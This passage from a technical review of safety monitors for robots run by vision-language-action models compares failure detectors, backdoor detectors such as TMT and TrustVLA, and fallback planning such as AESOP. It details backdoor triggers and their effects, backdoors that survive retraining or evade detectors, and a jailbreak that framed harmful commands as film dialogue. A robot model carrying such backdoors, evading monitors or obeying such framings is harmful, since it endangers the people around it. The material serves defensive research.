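On the same rollouts, SAFE's better version had an AUC of 0.81 after 60 actions. VLA-Scope becomes more accurate as it collects evidence, but waiting for that evidence delays any warning. The simulator allowed up to 220 actions, and a fifth of the successful attempts had finished by the 90th action.

The last column understates false alarms because it counts only the successes above the threshold at that moment. By the 60th action, 51% of the successful attempts had crossed the threshold at least once, along with 84% of the failed ones. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would have abandoned about half of the attempts that were going to succeed. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each successful attempt would reduce these false alarms, but the monitor would then detect fewer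 failures.

In one false alarm, the robot paused briefly while grasping an object under changed lighting, then completed the task. In one missed failure, the robot made small, unremarkable movements for 60 actions, barely moved between about actions 68 and 180, and did not finish within the 220 actions allowed.

The first stage makes mistakes too. If it classifies a scene as normal, the second stage doesn't run. This left 216 of the 1,400 attempts without a risk score, including 45 that failed.

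### Naming the kind of failure

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the type of failure, because a missed grasp and a wrong destination need different responses. The probe by Podolinsky and colleagues sorts failures into ten categories, such as picking up the wrong object, knocking something over, failing to grasp and getting stuck.

On unseen simulated tasks, the probe's first guess was up to 79% more accurate than always naming the most common category. On the physical arm, the improvement was 171% on familiar tasks but only 8% on unseen ones.

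These percentages are relative improvements, and the accuracy they imply is still low. The researchers give every category equal weight, so if all ten occur, always naming the same one scores 10%. An improvement of 79% would raise this to about 18%. With three guesses, the probe did up to 44% better on unseen tasks than always guessing the three most common categories, which would mean an accuracy of roughly 43%. A robot could use the three guesses to prepare for the worst of them, but it couldn't rely on the probe to identify the problem.

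### When a harmful command succeeds

All of these detectors look for task failure, but a robot that carries out a harmful command has not failed at its task. In *SAFE*, one of the Franka arm's tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate, and a rollout was labelled a success if the knife reached the plate. A command to put the knife within reach of a toddler could involve almost the same movement, and under the same rule that rollout would also be labelled a success if the knife got there.

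| | Robot completes the task | Robot fails at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless command | No alarm, correctly | Alarm, correctly |
| Harmful command | No alarm, and the harm occurs | Alarm, possibly after the harm has been avoided |

As a VLA improves at its work, more of the harmful commands it receives will fall into the bottom-left cell. This already happened in Chen and colleagues' paired scenes, where VLAs that improved at the safe tasks also completed more of the hazardous ones.

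Detectors based on movement can even miss ordinary failures if the robot's movements stay consistent while it fails. Ma and colleagues trained one version of FailureSpot only on the rough scores from the robot's movements, with no human labels. With π₀, its AUC on unseen tasks was 0.31, so it usually gave normal moments higher anomaly scores than failing ones. π₀ often fails by repeating the same missed grasp, which produces consistent action chunks. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or doesn't follow its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model that can judge what the robot is doing.

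Detectors that use the VLA's features have a better chance, because the features also reflect the scene and the instruction. In SAFE, the label y = 1 means "failed", but engineers could use it to mean "harmful" and train the same networks on smooth, successful rollouts of dangerous tasks. They would need many such recordings, preferably from a simulator, and SAFE's results on the physical arm suggest that the detector might not recognise new kinds of harm.

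In all these experiments, the robots failed on their own at ordinary tasks. None involved a jailbreak, a planted sign or a backdoor, so the results don't show how often the detectors would catch an attack. An attack that confuses the VLA might cause jerky movements or unfamiliar features, which these detectors could plausibly catch. An attack that makes the robot perform a different but familiar task would be much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues' paired scenes would be a simple first test, since a useful detector should raise an alarm when the robot puts a power bank on a cooktop but not when it puts one on a tray.

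## Can a hidden trigger in the model be caught while the robot runs?

Backdoors are hard to detect because the model behaves normally until its trigger appears. The robot maker doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is, and usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison. If the backdoor is in an LLM planner, the harm is at least visible in the plan, as in *MuTRAP* (2025), where the planner generated a command for a robot to cut a model hand. With a VLA, a monitor has to look for signs of the trigger in the model's activations or the robot's behaviour.

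### Why testing and retraining are not enough

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in networks that controlled two commercial robot arms. Without the trigger, the arms completed 8 to 10 out of 10 attempts at each task, such as sorting screws by colour. When the trigger, an ordinary workshop object, appeared in the camera's view, the arms dropped an item, as the researchers intended, in 8 to 10 out of 10 attempts.

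Conventional safety monitors check that an arm stays within its position, torque and force limits. An arm can drop a part or insert a battery backwards without exceeding those limits.

Retraining on clean demonstrations did not remove the backdoor. On the sorting task, the arm still failed all five triggered runs after each of three rounds of retraining. Covering suspicious parts of the camera image while the robot worked made all five runs succeed, but it assumes the trigger is in the background, away from the objects the robot handles.

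Some backdoors are designed to survive retraining. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes one called INFUSE, which still worked in 95.3% of attempts in the LIBERO simulator after the VLA had been retrained on clean data. Without the trigger, the VLA completed 95.0% of its tasks, compared with 96.4% for a normal model. A company that bought this VLA, adapted it to its own robot and tested it would probably not notice the backdoor.

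### How TMT scores each step

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors in VLAs. It is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection whose trusted set consists of rollouts without a trigger, whether or not the robot succeeded.

Each time the VLA receives new images and predicts an action chunk (one query), TMT calculates two scores. The input score measures how unusual the tokens are that enter the VLA's main network. To learn what is normal, a small network f trains on mixtures of benign tokens X and random noise ε:

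Z = (1 − t)X + tε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives Z, t and the average c of the previous query's tokens, and learns to predict ε − X. While the robot runs, TMT sets t = 0, so Z is simply X. The noise is now impossible to predict and averages zero, so the best prediction is −X. The score measures how far the network's prediction is from this:

s = ‖X + f(X, 0, c)‖² / (Nd)

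N is the number of tokens, and d is the number of values in each. The score should be close to zero for inputs like those in training and larger for unfamiliar ones.

The layer score measures whether the tokens change in the usual way between two neighbouring layers. If H₁ and H₂ are the tokens' values at those layers, the change is

Δ = (H₂ − H₁) / σ,

where σ is the typical size of the change. A second network predicts Δ from H₁, and the score is the average squared error for the tokens with the largest errors. Suppose the network predicts that a token with two values will change by (1.8, 0.1). If the real change is (2, 0), the average squared error is 0.025. If a trigger makes the change (0, 3) instead, it is 5.8.

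TMT raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. It sets both thresholds from the highest scores in separate benign rollouts to limit false alarms over a whole rollout.

### How quickly TMT detects a trigger on new tasks

The researchers trained TMT on three of the ten long tasks in LIBERO and tested it on the other seven. They used a version of OpenVLA with three kinds of backdoor. BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, GoBA makes it handle an object the attacker chooses, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

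| Backdoor | Detection rate | Benign rollouts with at least one alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 queries |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 queries |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 queries |

The delay is the time from the trigger's appearance to the first alarm, and the average excludes rollouts that TMT missed. Whether a delay matters depends on the attack. A robot reaching for the wrong object still needs time to grasp and move it, so an alarm within a query or two could prevent harm. But an attack that opens the gripper makes the robot drop a knife at once. If the VLA executed five actions per query, as π₀ did in Ma and colleagues' tests, a delay of 5.7 queries would be about 28 actions, so the alarm would come after the knife had fallen.

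The delay also depends on the VLA. With GoBA, it averaged 0.9 queries on π0.5 but 9.9 on a smaller model called VLA-Adapter, although TMT detected more than 80% of the attacks on both.

Some of the errors came from the thresholds. For DropVLA, the AUC was 1.00, so almost every triggered rollout scored higher than every benign one. A lower threshold could have caught most of the attacks that TMT missed, but the researchers had no triggered rollouts to help them choose it. For GoBA, the false alarm rate rose from 0.6% when TMT had trained on all the tasks to 8.6% on new ones. *SAFE* had the same problem when its thresholds came from familiar tasks.

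*TMT* also provides the missing test of failure detectors against backdoors. On the new tasks, the part of Römer and colleagues' monitor that looks for unfamiliar observations detected none of the BadVLA attacks, 5% of the GoBA attacks and 26% of the DropVLA attacks. Xu and colleagues' detector caught at most 10% of any one type of attack. It also raised alarms on about 40% of benign rollouts in the GoBA and DropVLA tests, so it did not reliably distinguish a new task from an attack.

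On a physical arm, TMT detected every GoBA attack on two new tasks, with no false alarms. But each task had only 30 rollouts, and a much simpler detector, which looked for unfamiliar robot states, did just as well. In the simulator, that detector caught less than 1% of GoBA attacks, so the physical test was probably too easy to show what TMT adds.

### TMT relies on an earlier incident

A VLA has many layers, and TMT's layer score covers only one pair of neighbours. To choose the pair, TMT first needs an incident on a familiar task:

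1. The input score flags a suspicious rollout.
2. TMT compares the prediction errors between every pair of neighbouring layers with the errors in benign rollouts.
3. If the errors are unusual enough, TMT treats the rollout as a confirmed incident. Nobody has to label it as an attack.
4. TMT selects the pair with the largest standardised error and monitors that pair from then on.

The results for new tasks therefore describe TMT after it has found one attack. Until then, it has only the input score, which detected all the BadVLA attacks on new tasks but only 0.6% of the GoBA attacks and 15% of the DropVLA attacks. TMT would probably miss a GoBA or DropVLA trigger that first appeared during a new task. It would be much more likely to catch one that first appeared during a familiar task, where the input score alone detected 95% to 100% of attacks.

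This is a serious limitation. One attack may be all an attacker needs, and a robot maker that learned of a backdoor would have good reason to stop using the model.

After an incident, the maker could also try to repair the model. The researchers retrained each VLA to respond to images with the trigger as it had to the same scenes without it. Success on triggered tasks rose from almost zero to 92–96%. Unlike detection, this repair requires knowing the trigger well enough to recreate it.

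### TrustVLA checks every frame and searches only when needed

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the trigger occupies a small part of the camera image. Its monitor runs a quick check on every frame. If the check flags a frame, a slower search looks for the part of the image responsible.

The quick check estimates how much evidence the VLA has accumulated for each part of the image. At every layer, it passes each token's activations through the part of the model that normally predicts words, which produces a score for each of the V entries in the model's vocabulary. The exponentials of these scores add up to the evidence E, and the token's uncertainty is

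u = V / (E + 2V).

Suppose V is 4 and three parts of the image have evidence of 2, 8 and 24. Their uncertainties are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.13. If a trigger multiplies all the evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02 and move closer together.

The check combines five measurements:

- the average uncertainty over all layers and tokens
- the lowest uncertainty
- the strongest evidence at any layer
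- the average evidence in the late layers
- how much uncertainty varies across the image at the first layer.

The method standardises each of the five measurements against benign rollouts, reverses the sign of the two uncertainty levels so that higher always means more suspicious, and adds the results. Fu and colleagues describe unusually uniform uncertainty as a main sign of a trigger, but four of the measurements respond instead to strong evidence or low uncertainty, and the fifth responds when uncertainty in the first layer is unusually uneven.

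If the total exceeds a threshold set from benign rollouts, the search begins:

1. TrustVLA finds image tokens that receive more attention in the late layers than in the model as a whole.
2. It groups them into small candidate regions, each covering at most about 6% of the image.
3. It masks each region in turn and repeats the quick check.
4. It selects a small region whose removal brings the total back below the threshold.
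5. It fills in that region to match its surroundings, and the VLA continues with the repaired image.

If no region passes step 4, TrustVLA reports the problem instead of attempting a repair.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers also finds and replaces suspicious parts of the image. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduced attack success on four physical tasks from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%. A red bottle cap was harder to remove than a checkerboard pattern, probably because the cap looked like part of the scene.

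### How well TrustVLA restores the task

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA with the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 benign rollouts for each backdoor.

Without TrustVLA, the robot never completed a task when the trigger was present. The table shows the share of tasks it completed with TrustVLA running.

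| LIBERO tasks | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger present | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

TrustVLA flagged every triggered rollout on LIBERO-10, so the drop in success there came from poor repairs, not missed triggers. Giving the system the trigger's exact location raised average success with BadVLA from 90.2% to 96.1%. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from selecting the wrong part of the image.

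In benign rollouts, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each query, compared with slightly more than 100 milliseconds for the VLA itself. In triggered rollouts, the average delay rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds. The search ran on only 3% to 8% of those queries, which implies that each search took roughly 0.4 seconds. A delay that long could be safe while a robot reaches for a bowl, but perhaps not while it carries something past a person.

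TrustVLA was less successful on a physical arm controlled by π0.5. The trigger reduced success to 1 of 30 attempts on each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 of 30 for stacking blocks. Without the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded 17 and 28 times, so TrustVLA recovered most of the lost performance. A clean model succeeded at the strawberry task in 26 of 30 attempts, so this backdoor had already damaged normal performance enough for a careful buyer to notice.

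The quick check may be more complex than necessary. In a separate test on saved measurements, both the check and a simplified Mahalanobis distance detected every triggered case. Calibrated on 40 benign examples, the two methods had similar false-positive rates of 2.5% and 3.0%. With only five examples, the rates were 17% and 37%, so the check's main advantage was needing less data.

### Which backdoors each monitor can catch

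BadVLA is the only backdoor that both papers use in their own tests. TMT also tests TrustVLA on GoBA and DropVLA, using the same new tasks as before.

| Backdoor | TMT, detection rate | TMT, false-positive rate | TrustVLA, detection rate | TrustVLA, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

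TrustVLA's result on GoBA is more damaging than its result on DropVLA. DropVLA's trigger includes a word in the instruction, which TrustVLA was not designed to handle, but GoBA's trigger is a physical object in view of the camera. Unfamiliar tasks don't fully explain the failure on GoBA. Even when calibrated on benign rollouts from all the tasks, TrustVLA detected only 19% of GoBA attacks and raised false alarms on 22% of benign rollouts.

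A likely explanation is that GoBA makes the robot approach, grasp and carry an object much as it would in normal work, so the model's internal evidence may also look normal. But TMT's researchers had to adapt TrustVLA for this comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so an independent test would be more convincing.

TMT needs the earlier incident and enough benign rollouts to train two networks. TrustVLA needs only a small set of benign rollouts, but its repair works only if the trigger is in a small part of the image that the robot doesn't need. *TrapVLA* (2026) shows that words alone can trigger a backdoor on a physical robot while the camera image stays the same, so TrustVLA has no region to repair. TMT was tested on a trigger that combined a word with a mark in the image, but not on one made only of words.

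Backdoors designed to evade detectors can be much harder to catch. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), such backdoors reduced one detector's success rate from 96–98% to 1–18%. Fu and colleagues adapted two backdoors to evade TrustVLA and still detected all 100 triggered rollouts, but they tested only one evasion method on one set of tasks.

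## What should the robot do once an alarm sounds?

When a monitor raises an alarm about a chatbot's answer, the chatbot can refuse to reply without causing physical harm. Stopping a robot can be dangerous because it may already be moving or holding something. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and one that hovers runs down its battery. If a robot arm freezes while holding a pan of hot oil, someone else has to deal with the pan.

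Putting the object down isn't always possible either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can set down only if it can reach a suitable surface. It then has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before it continues, and it may need help or have to give up the task.

### Recognising a scene that could confuse the robot

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) studied scenes in which stopping was itself the failure. Tesla's driving software had disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on a truck and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The researchers call these scenes semantic anomalies, meaning that each object is familiar but the combination is misleading. When they recreated such scenes in a driving simulator, the car stopped in the middle of intersections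 and on the freeway.

The monitor checked the scene twice a second. An object detector listed the objects in view and their locations, such as "near the road", and an LLM reasoned about whether any of them could make the car behave unsafely. The LLM was text-davinci-003, which is now very old.

The monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of 1,585 normal observations. The two rates are not comparable, because an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised even one alarm while it was in view, whereas false alarms were counted per observation. At two observations per second, the monitor raised a false alarm about every two seconds of normal driving. Most of the errors came from the object detector. When the LLM received correct descriptions, it detected all 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 8% of normal observations.

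A Mahalanobis distance on the image features detected only 48% of the anomalies, and a measure of the object detector's uncertainty detected 30%. But the uncertainty measure was much better at identifying the object detector's mistakes, so the methods complement each other.

### AESOP: a fast alarm and a slower decision

The 2023 monitor raised alarms but didn't choose a response, and an LLM's reasoning can take too long for a moving robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a three-part system called AESOP.

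The first is a fast detector. It turns a description of the current scene into an embedding e and compares it with stored embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. The simplest version of the score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ),

so a scene that closely resembles any stored one gets a low score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that the stored scenes get when compared with each other. The detector can't tell whether an unusual scene is dangerous.

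The second part is a slower LLM that runs only after an alarm. It receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field or a parking lot. It then either chooses a fallback or decides that the robot can continue.

The third part is the controller, which has to keep the fallbacks available while the LLM reasons. Engineers first set K, the longest time the LLM may take, and T, the time within which the robot must be able to reach safety. The controller then works as follows:

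1. At every control step, it plans a path to the robot's goal and a path to each available fallback. Each fallback path must end in its safe region within about T.
2. It requires all the fallback paths to use the same commands for the first K steps. In symbols, uⁱ = uʲ over those steps for every pair of fallbacks i and j.
3. It also requires the path to the goal to share its first command with the fallback paths, so normal progress never uses up the last chance to reach safety.
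4. After an alarm, the robot moves along the shared part of the paths while the LLM reasons. The controller updates the paths at each step and shortens the remaining waiting time.
5. When the answer arrives, the robot resumes its task or follows the path to the chosen fallback.

Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one fallback is always available, and that every fallback offered to the LLM when the alarm sounds stays reachable until the LLM answers. The proof assumes that the controller's model of the robot's motion is accurate, that the robot starts with a feasible fallback, and that the LLM answers within K. It does not show that the LLM will choose the right fallback.

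### A worked example with a drone

If a robot travels at speed v, waits for a time τ and then brakes with deceleration a, it covers

d = vτ + v² / 2a.

In AESOP's simulations, the drone in the illustrated flight averaged about 2.5 m/s, and the LLM had 1.5 seconds to answer. Suppose the drone can brake at 2.5 m/s². If it keeps flying at that speed while it waits, it travels 3.75 m before the answer arrives and another 1.25 m while braking, or 5 m in total.

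Now suppose the drone can land in a field between 2 m and 4 m ahead or a parking lot between 7 m and 9 m ahead. It must come to rest over one of them within four seconds. For simplicity, we assume it can't fly backwards or exceed 2.5 m/s.

| While the LLM reasons, the drone | Position after 1.5 s | Where it can come to rest within 4 s | Field | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps flying at 2.5 m/s | 3.75 m | 5.00–8.75 m | Missed | Reachable |
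| Stops at once and hovers | 1.25 m | 1.25–5.00 m | Reachable | Missed |
| Slows to 2 m/s | 3.05 m | 3.85–8.00 m | Reachable | Reachable |

The robot can keep both options open only by slowing down. AESOP's controller finds a suitable speed without a separate rule for this, because the shared part of the plan has to work for every fallback.

The result depends heavily on how long the language model takes to answer. In Sinha and colleagues' measurements for their physical drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason and answer over the internet, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s would travel 47 m in 18.9 seconds. Newer models have different delays, but K has to cover the slowest answer, not the average one.

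### What AESOP's tests showed

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights and counted how often the drone reached the region that the LLM had chosen. A controller that started looking for an escape route only after the alarm succeeded in 15% of flights. A controller that kept fallbacks available but ignored the LLM's delay succeeded in 23%, and AESOP succeeded in every flight. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but a flight counted as a success even if the LLM had chosen a bad region.

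The LLM's choices need to be tested separately. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

The researchers tested the fast detector on Elhafsi and colleagues' driving scenes:

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
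| Text embeddings, MPNet (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% |
| Image embeddings, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, text, without step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, images, with step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the fast detector outperforms GPT-4's reasoning. The comparison may be unfair on these scenes, because the text embeddings came from correct lists of the objects in view, while GPT-4 apparently received lists from the error-prone object detector. The speed advantage is much clearer. With MPNet, detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.

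Detection with image embeddings also depended on which examples were stored. When these came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, CLIP's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57%, because normal but unfamiliar streets looked anomalous.

The system diverted a physical drone to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, but the LLM correctly let the drone land. These demonstrations show that the parts can work together, but they don't measure how often the parts fail.

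AESOP was designed to handle unusual surroundings rather than attacks, so a jailbroken robot that secretly films someone in an ordinary office would probably not trigger its detector.

### Preparing the fallbacks in advance

Engineers chose AESOP's fallback regions, but they can't map a safe landing place for every street. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, FORTRESS, that finds such regions while the robot works normally. A vision-language model looks for places that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near a person or a source of heat.

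FORTRESS responds to an alarm without waiting for either model. It uses embeddings to compare descriptions of nearby places with the listed dangers, then plans a path that avoids the matches. It can treat a person on a ladder as a hazard even if a person and a ladder are each safe separately.

On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model detected 82% of unsafe descriptions and passed 98% of safe ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Two other embedding models scored only 0.73 and 0.66, so a robot maker would have to test several. The vision-language model sometimes suggested landing places close to people or cars.

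*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a lightweight detector that also locates the anomaly in the image, which could help a robot choose what to avoid. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) discusses AESOP, FORTRESS and an older approach in which the robot switches to a separate safety controller when a short-term prediction shows danger.

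An attacker may also try to make a slow model's answer run long, which would break AESOP's assumption about K. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends strict limits on the time and length of each answer, and a simpler response to use when the model reaches them.

### Other ways to respond

Prepared fallbacks suit drones and cars, which have to end up somewhere safe. Other robots have more choices.

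| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A position in which stopping is safe | The robot may block an exit or keep holding something hot |
| Replace the plan, as RoboGuard does | A safe alternative | The user's task may go undone |
| Explain the problem and replan, as the "safety chip" does | Time, and a planner that cooperates | A compromised planner may propose another harmful plan |
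| Steer back to safety | A recovery method trained or designed for the robot | It may begin too late |
| Hand over to a person | Someone available who understands the situation | People may respond slowly or wrongly |

A robot can try several responses in turn. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes starting with a tested braking manoeuvre. If that fails, the robot retraces its last movements to a state where it had safe options, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. Braking first makes sense only if engineers have checked that it is safe in every situation the robot might meet.

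A person is usually slower than an LLM, so the robot has to stay safe while it waits. In principle, AESOP's controller could treat a human operator as a slow decision-maker with a larger K. But a drone flying at 2.5 m/s would travel 25 m during a ten-second wait, so it would have to slow down much more or go straight to a holding area.

### Steering back to safety

Control theory offers a way to combine the alarm and the response. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) that a monitor should judge an action by whether the robot could still avoid harm afterwards.

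They start with a safety margin ℓ, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative in a collision. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over π (min over t of ℓ(sₜ)),

where π is a way of acting from now on and sₜ is the state of the world at time t. V is therefore the smallest margin that the car will have if it does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, a collision is already unavoidable.

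The monitor estimates the same quantity for each possible next action. Suppose the estimates are −0.3 m for driving straight, 0.2 m for steering left and 0.9 m for steering right. If the LLM proposes steering left, the monitor allows it. If the LLM proposes driving straight, the monitor replaces that action with steering right.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small LLM, called ReGuard, to make these estimates from written descriptions of a simulated road. The car moved at a constant speed, so it could steer but not stop. When ReGuard steered throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5%, and a version of the method that knew the exact position of everything did so in 85.2%.

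ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It identified only 56% of the actions after which its recovery would fail, so it would sometimes let the car go too far to recover.

The researchers also used ReGuard and a monitor that flagged danger and stopped to supervise other LLMs. The stopping monitor had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm. A real car would have kept moving. Adding a separately trained recovery method didn't help much, because the monitor had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. By the time it raised an alarm, steering away was often impossible.

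In another test, ReGuard could only advise a human driver simulated by an LLM. Its warnings raised the share of safe trips from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Real drivers may behave differently, but the results suggest that handing a problem to a person doesn't guarantee a good response.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. Engineers can build one for collisions fairly easily, but simulating all the ways a household task can go wrong would be much harder.

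### Whether the task can still be saved

After the immediate danger has passed, the robot may be able to finish its task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this was possible. They saved a simulated robot's state at many points during failed rollouts and tried different responses from each point.

For one VLA under changed conditions, 14 of 66 failed rollouts contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. A second attempt could end differently because the researchers added small random variations to the movements. They then added a scripted recovery in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back before the VLA resumed. Either continuing or using the script would probably have succeeded from some point in 34 of the 66 rollouts. In some other settings, the same script reduced the chance of success.

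The alarm also has to sound early enough for a retry to work. In one failed rollout of 220 steps, step 48 was the last point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by trying again. An alarm at step 100 would have been correct but too late to save that attempt.

Recovery can work well on a narrow task. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a physical robot packing reels had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them and the robot recovered from 13, with no unnecessary recoveries. *RESETTLE* (2026) reports a method that takes 0.084 seconds to detect a problem and calculate a correction, not counting the time the robot takes to move. These recoveries repair failed tasks, but the robot shouldn't resume a task if the instruction itself was malicious.

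### Recovery and human override

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts these decisions in a separate software layer between the planner and the robot. Before an action, the layer can allow it, modify it, forbid it or refer it to a person. While the robot moves, the layer can let it continue, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand over control.

For example, a robot fetching an object from a shared workspace might be allowed to grasp it, but with less force and at a lower speed. If a person comes close, the layer pauses the robot and alerts a supervisor, then lets the robot resume when the area is clear. A robot in a simulator that fails to grasp an object might try again, but a physical robot holding something fragile might have to wait for a person's approval.

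Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. When a violation, such as excessive force or a person coming too close, occurred during an action, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without monitoring. The robot recovered from 90.7% of failures, but returning to an earlier state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions can't be undone.

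These figures are weak evidence of how the layer would perform on a real robot. It detected 61.3% of violations during movement, but the researchers had set the simulated detector's average sensitivity to 60%, so the result mostly reflects that setting. It detected a person coming too close in only 24.8% of cases, because most of the test settings left that check off. The layer blocked every risky action that lacked human approval, which shows that the mechanism works. But the researchers simulated the approvals at random, so the test does not show whether people would make good decisions.

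The comparison with RoboGuard is also somewhat unfair. The "RoboGuard-style" system in the tests detected no violations during movement, but it lacked the repeated checks that the real RoboGuard makes when its world model changes.

### Limits that don't depend on the language model

Barez argues that a robot needs safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, because the models' own safety training fails easily. In tests he describes, robots refused blunt commands to hit someone but stopped refusing when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. His article is an opinion piece that tests neither, but both would work regardless of how an attacker worded an instruction.

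A control barrier function is one way to enforce a protected zone. It is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the zone. The controller permits only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a person who is standing still. If x is the distance between them and r is the radius of the protected zone, then h = x − r. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the inequality becomes

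v ≤ α(x − r).

With r = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2.5 m away and 0.5 m/s from 1 m away. At the edge of the zone, it may not move any closer. If the planner requests 1 m/s when the limit is 0.5 m/s, the controller reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, regardless of the planner's reasoning.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ α(x − r) − w. At a distance of 1 m and a walking speed of 1 m/s, v can be at most −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a wall is behind it, it has no permitted movement. The formula also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A heavier robot needs a larger margin that includes its stopping distance.

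Taheri and colleagues cite VLSA, which uses control barrier functions to stop a VLA from colliding with objects. They also describe a filter for navigation robots that turns spoken safety instructions into limits on movement, then changes the planned path as little as possible to stay within them. The filter still depends on software interpreting the instructions correctly. Ganai and colleagues point out that control barrier functions need an accurate model of the surroundings and a precise definition of failure, which engineers often can't provide in an unfamiliar home.

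Protected zones, like RoboGuard's rules, cover only the people the robot has detected. *Physical AI* warns that one sensor failure can defeat several safeguards at once, for example if the robot uses the same faulty camera to check a movement and to choose a fallback.

An emergency stop avoids much of this dependence if a person can press a button that acts directly on the motors. Safety standards for industrial and service robots already require emergency stops, according to Qin and colleagues. The stop still has to suit the machine. An arm should keep its grip and hold its position, because cutting the power could make it drop the pan of hot oil.

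### Harm without a collision

Limits on distance, speed and force can't prevent harm that a robot can do while staying within them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that jailbroken robots have carried out several of the harms used to test RoboGuard. A protected zone could prevent collisions with people, but a robot can look for a weapon or park in front of an exit without going near anyone.

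Covert surveillance is even harder to prevent, because a robot can film someone from across a room while moving slowly or standing still, and its movements may be the same as when it is waiting for an instruction. A person could press the emergency stop only if they realised that the robot was watching them. Prevention requires checking the instruction or the plan, or limiting what the camera may record and where the recordings may go.

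## How should false alarms be weighed against missed attacks?

Even a false alarm stops the robot, leaves a job undone, or requires someone to come and look. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare danger is, how much harm each kind of error does, and how well the monitor's error rates are known.

### When danger is rare, most alarms are false

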